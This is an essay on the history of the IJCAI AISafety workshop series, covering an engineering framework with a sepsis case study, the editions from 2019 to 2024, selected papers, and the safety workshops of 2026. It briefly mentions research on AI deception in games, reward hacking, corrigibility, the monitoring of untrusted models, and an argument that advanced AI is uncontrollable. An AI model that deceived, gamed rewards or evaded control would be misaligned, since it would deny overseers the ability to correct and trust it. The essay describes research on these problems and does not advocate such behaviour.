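McDermid was by now an organizer of both AISafety and SafeAI, but he and Jia wrote that attendance at such events, which both communities held regularly, was so skewed that the events "don't really act as a meeting of minds". They partly blamed the lack of common terms and a common framework. Some terms were easy to translate. Engineers would describe avoiding negative side effects, for instance, as avoiding hazards. Distributional shift resembles what they call robustness, as when a vehicle meets a flooded road unlike anything in its training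 data.

Their framework divides the work into three layers:

1. **System safety.** Safety engineers and experts in the application do the usual hazard analysis and derive from it safety requirements for the learned component and the rest of the system. Their safety case uses evidence from the other two layers.
2. **AI and machine-learning safety.** Developers collect data, train a model and verify that it meets the derived requirements. They are also responsible for "model alignment", which means that the model does what its designers intended, including avoiding hazards and coping with distributional shift.
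3. **Safety-critical software engineering.** Machine-learning code can have ordinary bugs. Programmers follow coding standards that rule out error-prone constructs, and use static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to find faults such as division by zero.

McDermid and Jia called this an "AI sandwich", because the AI work lies between two layers of safety engineering. Developers often rebuild a model every day as new data arrives, so the work goes back and forth between the top two layers.

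Their example was the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that causes an estimated one in five deaths worldwide. Doctors do not know the best treatment strategy. McDermid and Jia rebuilt another group's reinforcement learning system, which learned from hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). At every step, the system chose one of five dose levels for each, giving 25 possible actions.

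For the top layer, they used medical knowledge to identify one hazard, a sudden change in the vasopressor dose. A rapid increase can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a rapid decrease can make blood pressure fall too low. They set the threshold for a sudden change at 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute between one step and the next. A jump from the lowest dose level to the highest would exceed it. The original system recommended a change this large for 35% of patients, whereas clinicians had made one for 2.6%. From this they derived a requirement to bring the system's rate closer to the clinicians'.

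They then traced the hazard to possible failures in each layer. The engineers might have missed a safety constraint, the developers might not have trained the model thoroughly enough, or the code might have a defect. In the middle layer, McDermid and Jia found that the system chose each dose from a description of the patient's current state that did not include how the dose had changed since the previous step. They added that change to the description. They also changed the cost function, which the system minimizes in training, to penalize large changes in dose. The share of patients with a sudden change fell to 7.87%, a reduction of 77.5%.

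For the bottom layer, they ran the code through Pylint, a tool that checks Python programs. A log with no remaining errors would go into the safety case as evidence about the code, but it would not show whether the doses the system has learned to recommend are good.

The example connects the two communities' methods. The penalty works much like the side-effect penalties from Macao, except that someone had named the hazard in advance, so the researchers could measure whether the penalty reduced it. The case for safety is still weak, because the new rate was three times the clinicians' and the requirement did not specify how close the rates had to be. The comparison also covered only one hazard and could not show whether patients would do better.

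McDermid and Jia acknowledged larger problems. Standards for safety-critical systems often allow no more than one unsafe failure in 10 million operating hours. Machine-learning developers often accept error rates of a few percent, which in a self-driving car could mean many failures an hour. The strict targets apply to the whole system, so backup components could close some of the gap. It was also not obvious how to rank machine-learning methods by how much they reduce risk, which would let standards require stronger methods for riskier systems. Changing the cost function had been fairly easy, but with other kinds of learning, engineers might need a separate monitor to enforce the constraint.

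They thought one of the most important open questions was whether the alignment researchers' list of problems could be mapped onto the engineers' stages of machine-learning development. They considered AGI "a distant prospect", and their model had no separate place for it. But they thought the causal influence diagrams from Macao, which resemble models that safety engineers use, might connect the two groups' work.

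### The consortium and later accounts of the field

By February 2021, the organizers were recruiting for a Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS). *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2021) includes an invitation for people at that year's SafeAI to join. Richard Mallah was the consortium's executive director in 2021, chosen for his earlier work mapping the field, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Richard Mallah*.

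*Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), an entry in an online directory of standards organizations, describes the consortium's aim as an interactive knowledge base, built by consensus and continuously developed. For each part of AI safety, the knowledge base would cover terminology, technologies, research gaps, resources, active people and groups, and links to other subjects. The entry is still marked "Active" but was last updated on 1 October 2021. CLAIS does not appear to have published the knowledge base or anything else, and it shows no sign of activity after 2021. The organizers had planned to do most of the work in person at AISafety and SafeAI, so the move to online meetings may have hurt the project.

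In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) took a different approach to surveying the field, reviewing 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from searches that ended in November 2023. They sorted the risks into eight types, building on DeepMind's categories. The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers in data, and the smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which included work on corrigibility. They concluded that AI safety extends older work on the safety of technology, and argued against defining it by existential risk because that definition can put off people who work on safety for other reasons.

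That is close to the case for the Landscape, but their method favours the engineering side. Their search terms included "robust", which would tend to bring in papers on noisy data. They also left out online forums and most papers without peer review, and acknowledged that they could have missed important work by doing so.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is closer to what CLAIS had in mind, because it came out of a meeting. A committee of eight, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, wrote a draft for a conference in April 2025 and revised it after participants commented. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Mallah and Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed, but the committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and other recent research agendas, not on the Landscape.

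The document groups research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. The part on development follows the engineers' sequence of specifying what a system should do, designing it, and verifying that it meets the specification. The part on assessment includes the risk of losing control of an AI system, so the document covers both communities' concerns. It excludes policy research, which participants at Bloomberg's offices had wanted to add. The contributors were more cautious about terminology than the Landscape's organizers. They defined assurance, alignment, AGI and other terms only for use in the document, and did not claim that their definitions were better than anyone else's.

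## The editions from 2020 to 2024 and what followed

The workshop ran for three more editions after the Landscape project ended. Its proceedings contained 16 to 21 papers a year until 2022, then shrank by half.

| Edition | Place | Date | Form | Papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Macao | 11–12 August 2019 | At the conference | 21 |
| 2020 | Planned for Yokohama | January 2021 | Online | 16 |
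| 2021 | None | August 2021 | Online | 18 |
| 2022 | Vienna | 24–25 July 2022 | At the conference | 19 |
| 2023 | Macao | 21–22 August 2023 | At the conference, jointly with Safe RL | 9 |
| 2024 | Jeju | 4 August 2024 | At the conference, in person only | 8, from 11 submissions |

The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* came out on 16 July 2020, six months before the authors presented their papers. The 2021 count comes from dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021*, and the 2022 count comes from researchr, another online bibliography.

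In 2023 AISafety joined with Safe RL, a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. IJCAI's *Accepted Workshops* lists them as separate events in Vienna the year before. The committees agreed that a merger would make a more compelling program, according to Safe RL's *AI Safety*, but each workshop kept its own committee, deadlines and criteria for accepting papers. The joint volume, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (2023), has 14 editors and 9 papers. Safe RL put papers on its own website and let authors choose whether to publish in CEUR-WS as well, so the volume may omit some of what people presented in Macao. dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* lists only one paper in the session called "Safe RL".

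AISafety was a standalone workshop again in 2024. The organizers gave that edition a particular focus on reinforcement learning, but none of the eight papers mentions it in the title.

### New organizers and a longer call

Gabriel Pedroza of CEA LIST joined the editors in 2021. From 2022 he was listed first in both the call and the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022*. He later moved to Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software. By 2024 the organizing committee had shrunk to Pedroza, Huang, Chen and Fabio Arnez of CEA LIST. Arnez had presented a paper with Espinoza in 2020 on uncertainty in autonomous vehicles.

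Three of the eight founders (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and Mallah) had moved to a steering committee with McDermid, Castillo-Effen and Theodorou. Yu, Lecue and Ó hÉigeartaigh had left. Ó hÉigeartaigh last served as an editor in 2021, and after that Mallah was the only organizer from a group concerned with extreme risks.

In 2024, a program committee of 41 members reviewed the 11 submissions. Pedroza and colleagues list members from Audi, BMW, Renault, the parts maker DENSO, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Intel, and NASA's Ames Research Center. Others worked at Huawei, IBM, Thales and the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Nobody on the list gave OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

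The 2024 call from AISafety added language models to the workshop's rationale. The organizers wrote that generative AI could compromise human values with "harmful or untruthful responses", and they asked authors how to safeguard it. The list of topics grew from 18 in 2022 to 21 in 2024. The additions were detecting and mitigating risks, control shared by people and machines, and complying with recent AI regulations and standards by validating properties such as robustness, reliability and controllability. Side effects, corrigibility, reward hacking, scalable oversight and the safety of AGI stayed on the list.

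The keynotes in Jeju were about engineering. Konstantin Dmitriev described how aviation regulations for machine learning were evolving and presented a certification case study from start to finish. Loïc Cantat presented the findings of Confiance.ai, a French research program on trustworthy AI for industry. Yonah Welker gave a shorter invited talk on policy and AI for people with disabilities. Two of the eight papers dealt with generated or unfamiliar text, while others covered adversarial attacks, hardware errors in object detectors, and running different models in parallel in a vehicle so that one can compensate for another's errors.

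### An offer that loses money

One poster in the 2020 edition was on decision theory, a topic from philosophy. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by what the act brings about, while under evidential decision theory the agent also considers what the act is evidence of. The theories lead to different choices when somebody has already predicted what the agent will choose.

The standard case is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the closed box. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and usually ends up with $1,000. Defenders of the theory reply that such an agent did the best it could with the boxes it was given. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, the journal version of the poster,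 Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case that is harder to defend, in which the agent could walk away at no cost but makes a choice that loses money.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

Whichever box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3, or $0.75, on average. The buyer pays $1 for it and can expect to lose $0.25, so an evidential decision theorist buys nothing.

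A causal decision theorist reasons that today's choice can't change what is in the boxes, and so asks how likely each was to have been filled. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities the buyer gives to the seller having predicted box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. These add up to 1. Each box has money in it unless she predicted that one, so

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

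P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The two right-hand sides add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. At least one box therefore seems to be worth $1.50 or more, a profit of at least $0.50, and the theory recommends buying. For example, a buyer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller predicted box 1 and a 40% chance that the seller predicted box 2 values box 2 at 0.6 × $3, or $1.80, and buys it. The buyer then realizes that the seller probably predicted this choice and that the box is 75% likely to be empty.

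That loss is an average, and the two theories disagree about how to calculate such averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. The buyer expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, and so pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

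Much of the argument depends on whether anyone could predict the buyer, even slightly better than chance. If the seller is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects the buyer to leave. At 60% accuracy, that means between $2 and $2.50. A buyer could toss a coin to avoid being predicted, but causal decision theory never strictly prefers the coin, and a seller who can see the toss could empty both boxes. A deterministic computer program is in a worse position than most people, because a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

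Defenders can still accept the losses, or argue that such odd offers are irrelevant to which theory is right. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discussed the version with the $0.20 fee in *More troublesome sequential choices*.

### A failure rate for a classifier

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for estimating how often a neural network that classifies images will fail in use. Developers usually report the network's error rate on a test set, but this is a poor estimate if the test set differs from what the network will encounter, or if slightly altering the test images would change its answers. The method takes both problems into account. Xiaowei Huang, one of the workshop's founders, co-wrote the paper, and the British defence ministry's laboratory partly funded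 the research through a project on autonomous underwater vehicles.

They divide all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i they estimate λᵢ, the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, and Opᵢ, the probability that the next input in real use will come from it. The set of these second probabilities is the operational profile. The failure rate per input is

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

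Here is a made-up example with three cells for a network that reads traffic lights. Real cells would be far smaller.

| Conditions | Error rate in the cell | Share of inputs, city A | Contribution, city A | Share of inputs, city B | Contribution, city B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07% | 55% | 0.055% |
| Rain | 1% | 25% | 0.25% | 25% | 0.25% |
| Low sun | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 20% | 2% |
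| Failure rate | | | 0.82% | | 2.3% |

The same network fails almost three times as often in city B, because low sun is more common there. This arithmetic illustrates the engineers' rule that evidence has to be about a known setting.

To estimate λᵢ, Zhao and colleagues sample random inputs within the cell and compare the network's answers with the correct one, which requires each cell to have a single correct answer. Earlier work found that pictures of different things in real image datasets are always some minimum distance apart, so they make the cells smaller than that distance. If a cell contains data with conflicting labels anyway, they assume the network always fails there. If a cell contains no data, they take the network's most common answer as correct, which would hide any region where the network is usually wrong. They estimate the operational profile by fitting a smooth distribution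 to the data.

Their main example was a challenge from the train maker Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to label points on a square as if they were red and green lights. Zhao and colleagues used 62,500 cells. They also tried the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a set of small photographs.

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Average error over cells | Estimated failure rate in use |
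|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

On the square, the estimate is higher than the plain average because inputs are most common near the border between the two colours, where the network makes most of its mistakes. For the photographs, the estimated failure rate is almost three times the test error, so an engineer who relied on the test set would expect far too few failures.

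Zhao and colleagues also gave an upper bound of 0.4899% for the square, with 97.5% confidence. Their formula gives that figure only if the column they labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound should be about 0.9%.

The estimates for images are rougher. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so Zhao and colleagues compressed the images and examined only the most common cells, 23,000 of them for CIFAR10. At 6.74 seconds each, that is about 43 hours of computing. They also assumed that the dataset represented real use, but admitted that this is often untrue because developers tend to collect equal numbers of each kind of image. They doubted that any method with weaker assumptions was yet as rigorous. Later in 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* cited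 the workshop paper.

### The decline in alignment papers

The count below sorts the 91 papers in the six volumes into three groups to show whether the mix of subjects changed. It goes by titles, and by contents for papers already described. A paper counts as alignment if it is about what an AI system pursues or whether people can direct it, which includes values, rewards, preferences, side effects, deception and control. Otherwise, it counts as assurance and robustness if it is about how dependably a system works, which includes errors, attacks, unfamiliar inputs, testing, safety constraints and certification. Everything else counts as "other", including fairness, privacy, accountability, law and the poster on decision theory.

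| Year | Alignment | Assurance and robustness | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 21 |
| 2020 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| 2021 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 18 |
| 2022 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 19 |
| 2023 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2024 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 16 | 59 | 16 | 91 |

Alignment was the largest group of papers in 2019 but had none in 2023. If the 16 alignment papers were distributed at random over the six volumes, the chance of the last three containing at most one of them would be about 1 in 570. This figure somewhat overstates the certainty, since some authors wrote several of the papers. Some titles are also hard to classify, but the decline remains even if the two most doubtful papers are removed from the 2019 count and four doubtful ones are added to later years, which gives 7, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0 papers across the six volumes.

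Very few people wrote the alignment papers after 2019. Rachel Freedman wrote or co-wrote two of the three that dblp lists for 2020. One, with Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, was about systems that infer what people want from their choices. Such a system can err if it is wrong about which options a person had. For example, it might infer that someone likes soup when soup was the only dish left.

Roman Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote all three alignment papers in 2021. In the poster *Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI. An engineer who accepted this could not write a convincing assurance case for such a system and would have to keep it out of use.

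Francis Rhys Ward and two colleagues wrote the 2022 workshop's only alignment paper, on deception in games. Ward had written the 2020 post introducing the two communities to each other.

The proceedings are an incomplete record of the meetings. They leave out talks without papers, and in 2024 authors could opt out of the volume. That option might appeal to someone who wanted to publish elsewhere, since CEUR-WS never removes a paper. Opting out can't explain the zero for 2024, however, because Pedroza and colleagues list all eight accepted papers. There is more doubt about 2023, because Safe RL's authors had to opt in.

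The organizers kept asking for alignment work, so the calls for papers are an unlikely cause of the decline. Ó hÉigeartaigh left after the drop in 2020, so that departure can't have caused it. Alignment researchers gained other places to present. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held a Workshop on Machine Learning Safety in 2022, according to its *Morning Poster Session* (2022). ICML, another large conference, held a workshop in 2024 whose page, *Next Generation of AI Safety*, includes a paper by Dragan, Stuart Russell and three others. Dragan had been an AISafety author in 2020. But one author's move is weak evidence that these workshops drew papers away, and they came too late to have caused the 2020 drop. Assurance papers also fell, from 14 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, so whatever made the workshop shrink affected more than alignment.

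### IJCAI in 2025 and 2026

AISafety is not on IJCAI's workshop lists for 2025 or 2026, and no workshop on the 2025 list has "safety" in its title. The organizers do not appear to have announced that the series has ended, paused or moved.

Safety returned to IJCAI's workshop program in Bremen in August 2026, divided among several events. IJCAI scheduled these:

- SAFER, a one-day workshop to draw up a roadmap for trustworthy AI agents.
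- RobustifAI, one day on making generative AI reliable and safe.
- A half-day workshop on the safety of AI-generated content and the models that produce it, in its second year.
- TRUST-AI, a two-day European workshop on trustworthy AI, also in its second year.
- Safe Physical AI, a new two-day workshop on robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

The conference also held a public panel on safe AI agents, chaired by Mark Maybury. Its organizing committee, according to IJCAI, included Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had been an AISafety author in 2019 and a reviewer in 2024. The speakers discussed trust, open-source approaches to safety and how governance could keep up with AI agents, according to the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *IJCAI 2026* (2026).

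Safe Physical AI came closest to AISafety's original purpose. Its organizers said in their call, published by IJCAI, that they wanted to bring together people from robotics, AI safety, planning and governance, and to develop a shared understanding of basic concepts and types of risk, as the Landscape project had. The topics ranged from runtime verification to alignment and the monitoring of untrusted models. One was how to connect classical robot safety with statistical learning "beyond toy domains", work that the gridworld papers of 2019 had left undone. The program committee included Justin Shenk of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, as well as roboticists, lawyers and verification specialists.

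None of the workshop's six organizers had been on AISafety's committees in 2024. They gave each short paper seven minutes to present and seven for discussion, and offered mentors to early-career researchers. The workshop went ahead as planned, and AIhub's *#IJCAI-ECAI 2026* (2026) includes a post about a talk there by Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg on whether AI can be trustworthy at all.
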